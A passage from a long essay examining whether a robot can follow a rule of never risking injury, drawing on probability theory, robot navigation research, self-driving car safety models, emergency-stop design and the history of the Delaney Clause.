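These objections count against regularity as a general law, but they offer little help to a robot that must satisfy the zero-probability rule. In the examples, a possible event has probability zero because it is infinitely precise, as when the dart's centre lies exactly on a line or a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses. A scald can happen in a range of ways, because the tea can land anywhere on the woman's forearm and the cup can tip at any angle past the point where it spills. If the robot's uncertainty is spread over that whole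 range, the probability of a scald is above zero. The argument therefore needs only a weaker first premise, that a reasonable agent gives some probability to any *range* of outcomes it cannot rule out, and neither the dart nor the coin is a counterexample to that.

Some defenders of regularity, among them David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, would give the exact line on the dartboard an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Suppose the robot sets the cup down at a random place along the edge of a table, and the cup topples only at one exact point. The rule permits the action if we use ordinary numbers, because the probability of toppling is zero, but forbids it if we use infinitesimals, because the probability is then above zero. It would be odd for the choice of number system to decide whether the robot may serve the woman her tea.

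Even with infinitesimals, a possible outcome can have probability zero. Hájek imagines throwing the dart at an interval that itself contains infinitesimally close points, so that a single point again gets zero. He describes an "arms race" in which one side adds numbers and the other adds possibilities. In *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022), Alexander Pruss proves that whatever numbers are added, if the set of possibilities is large enough, no assignment of probabilities can give every possibility more than zero.

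Exact zeros also cause trouble for the weighing rule. Hájek compares an option that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½ with one that pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, but the first is surely better, since it can only help. Similarly, if one delivery is certain to be harmless and another scalds the woman only if the cup stops at one exact point, both have an expected harm of zero, and a robot that compares expected values has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Hájek and Easwaran therefore want a way to rank a possible event above an impossible one when both have probability zero. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to the rankings they propose.

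Hájek's other objection to regularity, which is more relevant to robots, is that an agent can also violate it by assigning no probability at all to a live possibility. His examples are fairly exotic, such as sets of points too irregular to have a size, but a machine does something similar whenever its software cannot represent an event. If a robot's software has no representation of cats, it assigns no probability to a collision with one, not even zero. When it adds up the probabilities of all the accidents it can represent, the total is the same as if it had assigned that collision a probability of zero.

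### Whether injury can ever be ruled out

The second premise is stronger than it first looks. A cup of water at 20 °C cannot scald anyone, but the thermometer may be faulty, or the robot may have picked up the wrong cup. Even if neither has happened, the probability that heat from the room will gather in the cup by chance is absurdly small but, according to physics, above zero. A scald is also only one kind of injury. The woman could slip on spilled water. Even if the robot is alone in the house, its battery could start a fire that spreads to the neighbours.

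Someone with enough imagination can tell a story in which any given physical action ends in injury. Most people would agree that a sensible agent should ignore the sillier stories because they are too unlikely to matter, but the zero-probability rule doesn't allow a robot to ignore a possible injury for that reason.

The rule is easier to defend if it forbids only actions that might injure someone according to the robot's model. The second premise is then false, since a model can rule out injury. In their 1994 paper on the First Law, Weld and Etzioni considered requiring a machine to prove that each action was harmless before taking it. They found the idea elegant but computationally intractable if the machine could reason about the world with full generality. Their own planner can give a guarantee because it assumes a fully predictable world.

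This version of the rule is usable. However, it makes the verdict depend on whoever wrote the model.

### How a small change in the model creates or removes a zero

Suppose the robot's hand passes 10 centimetres from the woman's arm, and the robot's estimate of the distance has a typical error of 2 centimetres. Engineers often describe such errors with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose tails get thinner but never reach zero. The robot hits her arm if the error in her direction exceeds 10 centimetres, or five standard deviations. The chance of that is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the hand passes at 20 centimetres, the chance falls to about 1 in 10²³, which is too small to matter but not zero. Under this model, every path in the house, even one at the other end of the corridor, has some chance of a collision.

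Another engineer might cut the curve off at four standard deviations, reasoning that the sensor is never wrong by more than 8 centimetres. This removes about 0.006 per cent of the distribution. The path at 10 centimetres now has a collision probability of exactly zero, so the rule permits it, even though the robot, the sensor and the woman's arm have not changed.

Neither engineer is clearly right. Nobody has tested the sensor often enough to know how it behaves ten standard deviations out, so the Gaussian tail there is a mathematical convenience. The cut-off is also a guess, and a sensor smeared with jam may well be wrong by more than 8 centimetres.

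The same thing happens in a Markov decision process, a common model for planning under uncertainty. The model consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. To find the states from which a robot can avoid injury with probability one, planning software first marks the injury state as forbidden. It then deletes every action that could lead to a forbidden state, and marks any state with no actions left as forbidden too. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The procedure checks only whether a transition is possible, not how probable it is.

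In a very simple model, the robot goes from the kitchen to the hallway and then to the woman's chair, with no other choices. If every transition leads where it should, the delivery is safe with probability one. An engineer then adds a transition from the hallway to "scald" with a probability of 1 in a trillion, to allow for a lamp falling on the cup. The software deletes the hallway's only action, so the hallway becomes forbidden and the robot can't leave the kitchen. At ten deliveries a day, the lamp would be expected to cause a scald about once in 270 million years. A transition with a probability of one half would have had the same effect on the plan.

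In a model with a finite number of states, an injury has probability zero exactly when it cannot happen. Any injury would occur after a finite number of possible steps, and such a sequence always has a probability above zero. The dartboard problem, in which a possible event has probability zero, therefore disappears, but sensitivity to tiny probabilities remains. This sensitivity also gives engineers an incentive to get approval by leaving rare accidents out of the model, since including them would keep the robot in the kitchen.

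### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Engineers who promise that a robot will not hit anyone usually attach operating assumptions to the promise. These are stated conditions, such as a top walking speed for people, under which the guarantee holds. A common example is the minimum distance that an industrial robot must keep from a worker if it is to stop before they touch. Without safety margins, the distance is

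*S* = *v*person × (*t*reaction + *t*stop) + *v*robot × *t*reaction + *b*

where *v* is speed, *t*reaction is the time the robot takes to notice the person and begin braking, *t*stop is the time it then needs to stop, and *b* is the distance it travels while braking. The first term covers the person, who keeps walking throughout. The rest covers the robot.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. Then

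*S* = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

The designer adds margins for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. If the robot starts to react whenever someone comes within that distance, it will have stopped before any contact.

But if the person runs at 3 metres per second, the same calculation gives 1.45 metres. A robot that reacts at 0.89 metres is too late. The runner reaches it after about 0.23 seconds, while it is still moving at more than half its original speed. The robot and the arithmetic both worked correctly, but the guarantee did not cover runners.

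A designer can assume a higher top speed, but the robot must then keep farther away. At 10 metres per second, roughly a sprinter's pace, the distance is 4.25 metres, and a tea robot that stayed that far from the woman could never hand her a cup. If the designer assumes no top speed at all, no distance is enough.

A guarantee of this kind still tells us something about probability. Write *A* for "all the operating assumptions hold". If injury is impossible whenever *A* is true, then

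*P*(injury) ≤ *P*(not *A*)

because an injury can happen only when some assumption fails. The proof turns a question about injuries into one about runners, worn brakes and dirty sensors, which may be easier to answer. To get a probability of exactly zero, though, the designer must know that the assumptions never fail.

### Proofs about where people can go

A fixed distance wastes a lot of space, because it treats a person who is walking away as if he might rush back at full speed. In *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, Liu, Roehm and colleagues describe a method that uses reachable sets to account for how people are moving. A person's reachable set at a future moment contains every position he could reach by then, given his current position and speed and some limits on how people walk. Liu and colleagues assume a top speed of 2 metres per second and a top acceleration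 of 0.6 metres per second squared, then enlarge the set to allow for body width and measurement errors.

The robot plans in short steps. At each step, its software takes the next planned movement and adds a complete stop immediately after it. The software computes the area the robot could occupy during this manoeuvre and compares it with the reachable sets of everyone nearby. If they don't overlap at any moment before the robot is at rest, the robot makes the movement. If they do, it continues the last manoeuvre that passed the test, which ends in a stop. The robot therefore always has a safe way to stop, as long as people stay within the limits.

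Liu and colleagues call this property passive safety, meaning that the robot is at rest before any contact. A person can still walk into it. Passive safety is a reasonable aim for a heavy warehouse robot, because most of the danger comes from the robot's own motion. It is less suited to the tea robot. If the woman turns round and bumps into the robot while it is waiting beside her, the tea may spill on her arm even though the robot was passively safe.

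In a simulated crowd moving the same way as the robot, the method allowed an average speed of 0.92 metres per second, compared with 0.27 with a standard safety field around the robot. Nobody in the simulation touched the robot while it was moving. The team also compared their model with video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich, who stayed within their reachable sets in 98.8 per cent of 20,084 test cases. In 229 of the 241 failures, people moved faster than 2 metres per second, and in the other 12 they changed direction too quickly.

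Liu and colleagues reject methods that accept a small probability of collision, because they consider this unacceptable for heavier robots. Yet their own proof rests on assumptions that people broke in more than 1 in 100 test cases. Collisions would be rarer than that, since a robot would also have to be close by and in the way, but their method would still carry a small probability of collision on such a street. They acknowledge that the model does not fit all pedestrians, and suggest either using it where people can be made to walk, as in a factory, or widening the limits, which makes the reachable sets larger and the robot slower.

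Published standards differ on what to assume about people. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard for driverless industrial trucks assumes that people will always stop, while the one for personal care robots assumes that people always move at full speed. The probability of injury from the same robot in the same corridor could be guaranteed to be zero under the first assumption but not under the second.

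The robot also has to know where people are. Many robots use neural networks to interpret camera images, and nobody can fully explain how such a network reaches its output. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes work by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues on "perception contracts", which state how large the network's errors may be. The researchers prove that the vehicle is safe if the errors stay within those bounds, but they offer only a statistical guarantee that the errors will do so. In the notation above, they prove that injury is impossible given *A* and estimate the probability of *A*.

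### Never the cause of a crash

Self-driving cars face a harder version of the problem because they cannot stop and wait for the road to clear. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They point out that no action on a motorway meets this definition, because a car surrounded by others cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. The only way for a car to make sure it is never surrounded is to stay parked.

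The three men, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a different aim called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Under RSS, a car need not avoid every crash, but it must never cause one. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules. The car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

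For the rule about hitting a car from behind, they calculate a minimum safe gap. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes hard and the rear car speeds up until it reacts:

*d* = *v*rear *ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*rear + *aρ*)² / (2*b*rear) − *v*front² / (2*b*front)

Here *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b*rear is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and *b*front is the hardest braking expected of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), *ρ* is half a second, and *a*, *b*rear and *b*front are 3, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 44 metres.

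When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has the response time to react, and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front. Each dangerous episode begins when the gap is just large enough, so braking ends it without a collision. The next episode begins the same way, as does every one after it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for following distance with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. It also turns the model into code that can detect where a simulated car departs from it.

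As with the industrial robot, the proof depends on its assumptions. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gap should have been 52 metres, and with only 44 the cars might crash. To allow for braking of any strength, the rear car must treat the car in front as if it were already stationary, and the gap grows to 83 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that larger values make the model more reliable but the driving more timid, to the point where traffic cannot flow. They want regulators to choose the values.

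The zero-probability guarantee in RSS also covers only the car's decisions. The sensors may still miss a vehicle, and for that its inventors accept a risk of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the figure they give for human drivers. They chose a proof for the decisions partly because demonstrating such a low rate by testing would take about 30 billion miles of driving. The proposal therefore combines a zero-probability rule for decisions with a threshold rule for sensing.

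The main technical criticism is that real roads vary too much for the formula. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how the vehicle's condition, the road's shape and the surroundings affect the safe distance. They found that a car which allows for the worst case may be far more restricted in how it can drive, and that in some situations it cannot guarantee safety. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye, so the criticism came partly from insiders.

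People also have to agree on what counts as causing a crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and treats the line between them as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A gap between cars that seems normal in one city may seem reckless in another. RSS would lead to zero accidents only if every car followed its rules, which isn't guaranteed on roads shared with human drivers.

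There is also a moral objection. A crash hurts people just as much when the machine is not to blame. Suppose the tea robot follows a rule of the same type, and nine scalds in ten happen because the woman suddenly moves her arm. If the designer holds that a reasonable person sits still while somebody hands her hot tea, the robot counts as causing only the tenth scald. Its probability of *causing* a scald is then 1 in a million per delivery, while her probability of being scalded is still 1 in 100,000. The fifth rule reduces this problem by requiring the robot to pull the cup back if it can do so without spilling tea on somebody else, but it doesn't protect her when the robot is too slow. Other drivers on the road have arguably passed a test and accepted a common set of rules, but an elderly woman in her own armchair has done neither, and if her hands shake, the designer should expect sudden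 movements.

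## What a robot does under a zero-probability rule

A robot that may never risk injuring anyone will spend much of its time standing still. Ordinary planning software can make a robot do this in a crowd even when nobody intended it. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem, in which the software classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough.

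### How a robot freezes

The robot first measures where each nearby person is and how fast they are walking, and predicts where they will be over the next few seconds. People speed up, slow down and turn, so the prediction is a region rather than a point, and the region grows the further ahead the robot looks. Suppose the robot knows a man's position with a typical error of 5 centimetres and his velocity with a typical error of 0.3 metres per second (illustrative figures). The typical error in his predicted position after *t* seconds is then

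*σ*(*t*) = √(0.05² + (0.3*t*)²)

or 0.3 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after four. A band that extends two typical errors to either side of the prediction is by then 4.8 metres wide, which is more than most corridors.

The software next compares possible paths for the robot by adding each path's length to a penalty for likely collisions. With one person in a large hall, some path avoids the predicted region. With ten people, the regions overlap and every path crosses at least one of them, so the robot stops. New measurements shrink the regions briefly, but the regions spread again when the software predicts a few seconds ahead, and the next calculation usually gives the same result. Sometimes the robot makes a long detour instead of stopping. In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) treats such detours as part of the same problem and warns that they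 can be dangerous.

A robot that tolerates some risk freezes only when many people are around. Under a zero-probability rule, one person is enough to freeze a robot that models its errors with a bell curve, because the curve never falls to zero anywhere in the building. If the robot instead assumes firm limits on how people can move, it freezes only when the areas they could reach block all its paths.

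Better prediction lets a robot cope with a denser crowd, but there is always some density at which it freezes. Trautman considered a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk. Each additional person takes up some of the floor, so the best remaining path gets worse until there is no free path left. Uncertainty can only add to the problem, since it enlarges the area that people might occupy. Even a sparse crowd can make the robot freeze if several people walk side by side down a corridor. They would move apart to let somebody through, but the software predicts their paths as though the robot weren't there.

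### Expecting people to make room

Trautman's remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. The software starts with a separate prediction for each of them, then multiplies in a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. If *α* is 0.99 and *h* is half a metre, the factor is 0.99 for two people 1.5 metres apart, 0.40 at half a metre, and 0.01 if they are in the same place. A future in which the robot and a man walk into each other becomes very improbable, while one in which each moves aside a little remains likely. The software searches for the most probable joint future, the robot takes its next step in that future, and the process repeats with new measurements.

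Trautman rejected a simpler model in which everybody gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot can correct its predictions. If it expects a woman to move aside but she keeps walking straight ahead, the evidence eventually outweighs that expectation, and the robot goes around her.

The remedy accepts some risk because the robot heads for a gap that has not opened yet, and a person looking at a phone may never move to open it. The formula includes this risk by setting the factor to 0.01, rather than zero, even when two bodies coincide. Under a zero-probability rule, the robot could not rely on anyone's cooperation.

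Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, through crowds of five to thirty people. Overhead cameras tracked everybody, but the software received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Customers hardly noticed the first version, so the team gave it a roughly human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The team completed 488 runs in about three months.

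An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. The team counted these runs as unsafe, so the figures measure near misses rather than injuries. The planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63 per cent), compared with 21 of 108 (19 per cent) for the planner that expected cooperation. A simpler cooperative version, which did not model where people were heading, was unsafe in 28 per cent of its runs.

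Trautman and colleagues concluded that cooperation could improve safety by a factor of about 3.3, but part of the difference comes from the crowds each planner met. The noncooperative planner had 58 runs in the four densest bands of the team's results, while the cooperative planner had only 21. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative one, and failed as often in each band as it did, about 32 per cent of its runs would have been unsafe. That is half the noncooperative planner's rate rather than a third, but still a considerable improvement. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, every planner consistently failed.

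The noncooperative planner usually failed because it found no safe way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. The planner that froze was a reactive one, which only moved the robot straight ahead, at up to 0.3 metres per second. It predicted people's movements half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and rejected any speed at which a collision seemed too likely. The team had tuned this limit on collision probability so that the robot was always safe.

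Of the planners tested, the reactive planner came closest to following a zero-probability rule. It had no unsafe runs, but when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, about eleven people in the 20-square-metre test area, the robot stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. People could not tell whether the stationary robot was switched off or waiting for them. The cooperative planner was nearly as quick as a human operating the robot by remote control at most densities.

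### When stopping causes the injury

In a factory, stopping is usually a good fallback, because cutting power to a robot arm bolted to the floor removes most of the danger. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay on its feet. *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, from Rainbow Robotics' manual for a legged robot, warns that the machine may lose its posture and sink to the ground after someone presses the emergency button.

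Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reported that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, warned that a humanoid that loses power could fall and crush someone. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries. Neura Robotics has designed its 176-pound humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, to collapse onto itself rather than topple. Another company, Dexmate, avoids the problem with a heavy wheeled base.

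A humanoid may also be in the middle of a stride when it is told to stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes the usual response as a fixed manoeuvre, with no check on whether the robot can stop safely from its current position. It proposes software that learns to estimate the probability that a stop will succeed. If the estimate is low, the robot switches to a fallback that damps the motion of its joints. This seems to be an improvement, though it makes even the decision to stop depend on a probability. Standing still has a *p(a)* above zero for a robot that can fall, so a zero-probability rule forbids that too.

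The existing rules for industrial robots did not fit such machines well, so ISO began a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that ISO approved the project in May 2025, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and hoped to publish it around May 2028. The standard is still a committee draft, and consultation on it has begun. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a legged tea robot in someone's home.

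A car's fallback action can injure someone even though a car does not fall over when it stops. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, and stopped. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not recognize that the woman was under the car. The taxi then pulled over to the side of the road, a standard fallback manoeuvre, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

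Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. But this car had someone underneath it and should have stayed where it was. A designer who chooses one fallback for both cases will get one of them wrong, and a car that tries to tell them apart can make a mistake, as this one did.

### When refusing carries a risk

The tea robot's refusal looks harmless, because a robot that stays in the kitchen spills nothing on anyone. But suppose the woman then carries her own tea, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of scalding herself each time. At ten cups a day, the expected number of scalds per year is

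with the robot: 3,650 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.04

without it: 3,650 × 1/20,000 ≈ 0.18

She can expect a scald about every five and a half years instead of every 27. In 100,000 such homes, the refusals would lead to about 14,600 extra scalds a year, none of them caused by a robot.

The result depends on how much tea she drinks without help. If she manages only two cups a day, her expected number of scalds is the same as with the robot. If she manages fewer, the robot's refusal lowers that number, but she loses at least eight cups a day. The comparison would also change if the robot's tea were much hotter than hers, or if she walked more steadily than her family thinks.

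Under a plain zero-probability rule, the robot refuses any action that might injure someone and ignores the consequences of refusing. The First Law also covers inaction, so when acting and refusing both carry some risk of injury, it rules out both. The robot still has to do one or the other, so its software needs another rule to choose between them.

The most natural addition is to pick the option with the lowest probability of injury. The robot then brings the tea, but it would also do so if its own chance of a scald were 1 in 21,000, so the standard is not strict. A worse problem arises if the woman decides to carry the cup herself. The robot is the safer carrier, so a rule based only on her safety requires it to take the cup out of her hands.

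### Robots built to obey the First Law

Researchers have built robots that behave much like this. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used one small wheeled robot that followed a version of the First Law and others that stood in for humans about to fall into a hole. The First Law robot simulated the results of its possible moves before choosing one. When one "human" was in danger, the robot moved into its path and prevented the fall. When two were in danger, it sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it lost so much time switching between them that both fell in.

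The First Law gives a robot no way to choose between two people when it can save only one, because it forbids letting either come to harm. Almost any way of breaking the tie, even a coin toss, would have saved more people than hesitating did.

*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) describes how Vanderelst and Winfield later repeated the rescue with two humanoid robots. One robot stood in for a person and walked towards one of two places in a small arena, either of which could be dangerous. The second robot inferred where the first was going from the direction the first one faced. If the destination was dangerous, the second robot could hurry to a point on the first one's path and make it turn aside. The second robot had information about which places were dangerous and assumed that the "person" would walk in a straight line.

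Alvarez and colleagues at the University of Bergen made the problem harder in a simulation. A human and a robot moved one square at a time across a 15-by-15 grid with lava on some squares. The robot did not know where the human was going. It could see only which way the human faced and how far away the lava was, and it treated the human as in danger once the lava was six squares away.

The robot blocked a human who was about to walk into the lava. The researchers then changed the human's goal so that the route passed near the lava without crossing it. The robot still tried to stop the human from reaching the goal. This did not break the First Law, which does not require robots to leave people alone.

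A shorter warning distance would have reduced such false alarms, but the robot would have reached some people too late. A human could also zigzag across the grid into the lava without ever facing it from a distance. No warning distance avoids both kinds of error, and a rule that forbids every injury gives the designer reason to accept more false alarms. In the tea example, the robot might stand in the kitchen doorway whenever the woman approaches the kettle.

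Alvarez and colleagues also pointed out that the robot can only estimate its chance of a successful rescue. A high chance may be good enough for a utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall consequences, but under the First Law the person must come to no harm. They asked whether a robot that tries to save somebody and fails has obeyed the law, and how much effort would be enough. The simulation was a student project with very simple rules, so it provides no evidence of how often a real robot would interfere. It does show that a robot can interfere without any software fault, because the simulated robot was doing what the law required with the information it had.

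### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

A government that bans a machine until it is almost perfectly safe has to make the same comparison as the tea robot. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated the harm such a delay could cause with driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

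They calculated the number of deaths under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them, and how much people would drive, rather than trying to predict the future. The early start saved more lives in nearly all of these cases, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

There are two reasons for this. Cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevent some deaths as soon as they replace them, and in the model the cars also improve with experience on the road. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If manufacturers could learn as much from simulations or from test cars with a human ready to take over, fewer people would die because of the wait. If a few serious crashes turned the public against driverless cars, an early start might delay the benefits.

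The totals also don't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that a lower overall rate of harm is not enough if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable road users or drive negligently. A car that saves a hundred drunk drivers and kills fifty pedestrians reduces total deaths, but it may be unfair to the pedestrians. The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

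These are good reasons to require more than a 10 per cent improvement, or to set separate limits for pedestrians and passengers, but they are weak reasons to wait for a car that never injures anyone, because people would keep dying in ordinary cars in the meantime.

### A zero-risk rule in law

The United States has tried a zero-risk rule for food. In 1958 Congress passed a food additives law with a provision, named after Representative James Delaney, that no additive may count as safe if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Delaney Clause applies no matter how little of the substance people eat or how unlikely it is to make them ill. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960.

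The rule was fairly well justified at the time, because nobody knew how to determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. But chemists learned to measure traces in parts per billion instead of parts per million, and toxicologists tested more substances at high doses on more animals. As a result, the same clause applied to more and more substances, some with extremely small risks.

In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It estimated that the dye Orange No. 17 would cause cancer in at most 1 in 19 billion people over a lifetime, and wanted to allow it in cosmetics. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the Delaney Clause permitted no exception, however small the risk.

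The clause could even make food more dangerous. It covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, and regulators applied it more strictly to new pesticides than to those already on the market. They could therefore refuse to approve a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older one with a larger risk. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council called this the "Delaney paradox" and recommended a single standard of negligible risk for all pesticides. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm.

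The rule still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The Delaney Clause required this even though the agency said that the dye affects rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people who ate it.

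As its software learns to foresee more kinds of accident, a robot bound by a zero-probability rule could refuse more actions, even if none of them has become more dangerous. The manufacturer of a kitchen robot would then have to choose between making it better at predicting accidents and leaving it able to act.

### Where a zero rule makes sense

A zero rule is much easier to defend when refusal deprives people of almost nothing. Consumers lose very little from the ban on Red No. 3, since manufacturers can use another dye or none. In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener available in the United States, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

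The weighing rule gives the same result in such cases. It permits an action with benefit *B* and probability *p* of causing an injury of severity *H* only if *B* > *pH*. When *B* is zero, the action fails this test for any *p* above zero. A robot that twirls a bread knife to amuse visitors could amuse them just as well with a wooden spoon. Using the knife adds no benefit, so there is no need to work out how likely the robot is to cut somebody.

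The inequality also explains why people favour a zero rule for grave harms. The weighing rule allows only probabilities below *B*/*H*, which shrinks as the injury gets worse. If a fatal burn is as bad as a billion cups of tea are good, the robot may deliver a cup only if the chance of killing the woman is below 1 in a billion. A single robot making ten deliveries a day would take about 270,000 years to make a billion of them, so nobody could check such a figure by watching it. Death is also irreversible, so the manufacturer cannot compensate the person who died. If the benefit is small and the harm is death, a designer may reasonably forbid the action instead of relying on a number that nobody can confirm.

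Errors in the estimates provide another argument. Suppose a robot may act if it calculates a chance of injury below 1 in a million. On 1 delivery in 10,000, it misjudges the scene badly, perhaps because of steam on the camera, and calculates a figure below the limit when the true chance of a scald is 1 in 10. These mistakes alone contribute

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

to the average risk, ten times the limit. Making the limit stricter might not help, because the robot could be just as confident in its mistake. A flat ban on carrying open cups would prevent these scalds, since it doesn't depend on the calculation.

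The people who supply the estimates may have reasons to prefer a low number. A manufacturer that profits from each sale has a motive to test its robots in the homes with the widest hallways, or to treat an accident as a fluke. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the true risk was 1 in a million or 3 in a million, but anyone can see whether a robot is carrying a hot drink. A limit is also easier to relax gradually than a ban, because each increase, from 1 in a million to 2 and then to 5, looks harmless.

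These arguments favour a ban on a type of action, such as lifting a boiling pan, more than a rule that the calculated probability must be zero. A manufacturer can still get a zero by leaving accidents out of the model. A ban is open to inspection, but it doesn't reduce the risk of injury to zero, because the robot could still roll over the woman's foot on its way to fetch a biscuit.

For the tea robot, carrying a boiling kettle over somebody's lap is a good candidate for such a ban. The burn could be severe, the robot may misjudge how still the person will sit, and going around the chair takes only a few seconds. Banning the robot from bringing tea at all would be a poor choice, because in the example the woman scalds herself five times as often when the robot refuses.

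## Whether it is ever right to impose a small risk of injury

Some moral philosophers, called absolutists, hold that certain acts are always wrong, however much good they would do. Kant held this about breaking a promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe about knowingly punishing an innocent person. On such views, a judge who knows the defendant is innocent must acquit him even if a riot follows. But judges are rarely certain, so an absolutist also has to say what the judge should do when there is a 1 in 50 chance that the defendant is innocent.

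### What an absolute ban implies about risk

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three ways a judge could apply an absolute ban on punishing the innocent when she is unsure of a man's guilt. She could refuse to convict if there is any chance of innocence, but then she would never convict anyone. She could apply the ban only when she is certain that the man is innocent, but then it would hardly ever apply. Or she could convict only when the chance of innocence is below some threshold. Huemer finds fault with all three and recommends giving up absolutism. On his view, the reason against punishing an innocent man has great but finite weight, so a large enough good can outweigh it.

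*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) describes a doctor who believes that she must never harm a patient. One of two drugs will cure her patient and the other will harm him, but she doesn't know which is which. If her rule forbids any chance of harm, she must not give either drug. If it forbids only certain harm, she may give either, even one that she is 99 per cent sure will harm him.

Absolutists sometimes say that the forbidden act has infinite weight against it. This looks like a separate answer, but in an ordinary expected-value calculation it amounts to forbidding any risk. If an injury has a value of −∞, an action that causes it with probability *p* has an expected value of

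*p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × benefit = −∞

for every *p* above zero. No finite amount of tea changes the result. The calculation also gives the same answer for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a scald as for a 1 in 2 chance, so the robot has no reason to prefer the safer delivery. If staying in the kitchen carries some tiny chance of starting a fire, that has a value of −∞ too.

An absolutist can keep the infinite weight without forbidding every risk, by refusing to multiply that weight by the probability, and Huemer does not claim otherwise. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, works out how far this approach can go. He imagines a man who has tickets for a big game this afternoon but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above everything else, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If the man made no promise, the game is worth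 20 units to him and the painting 5.

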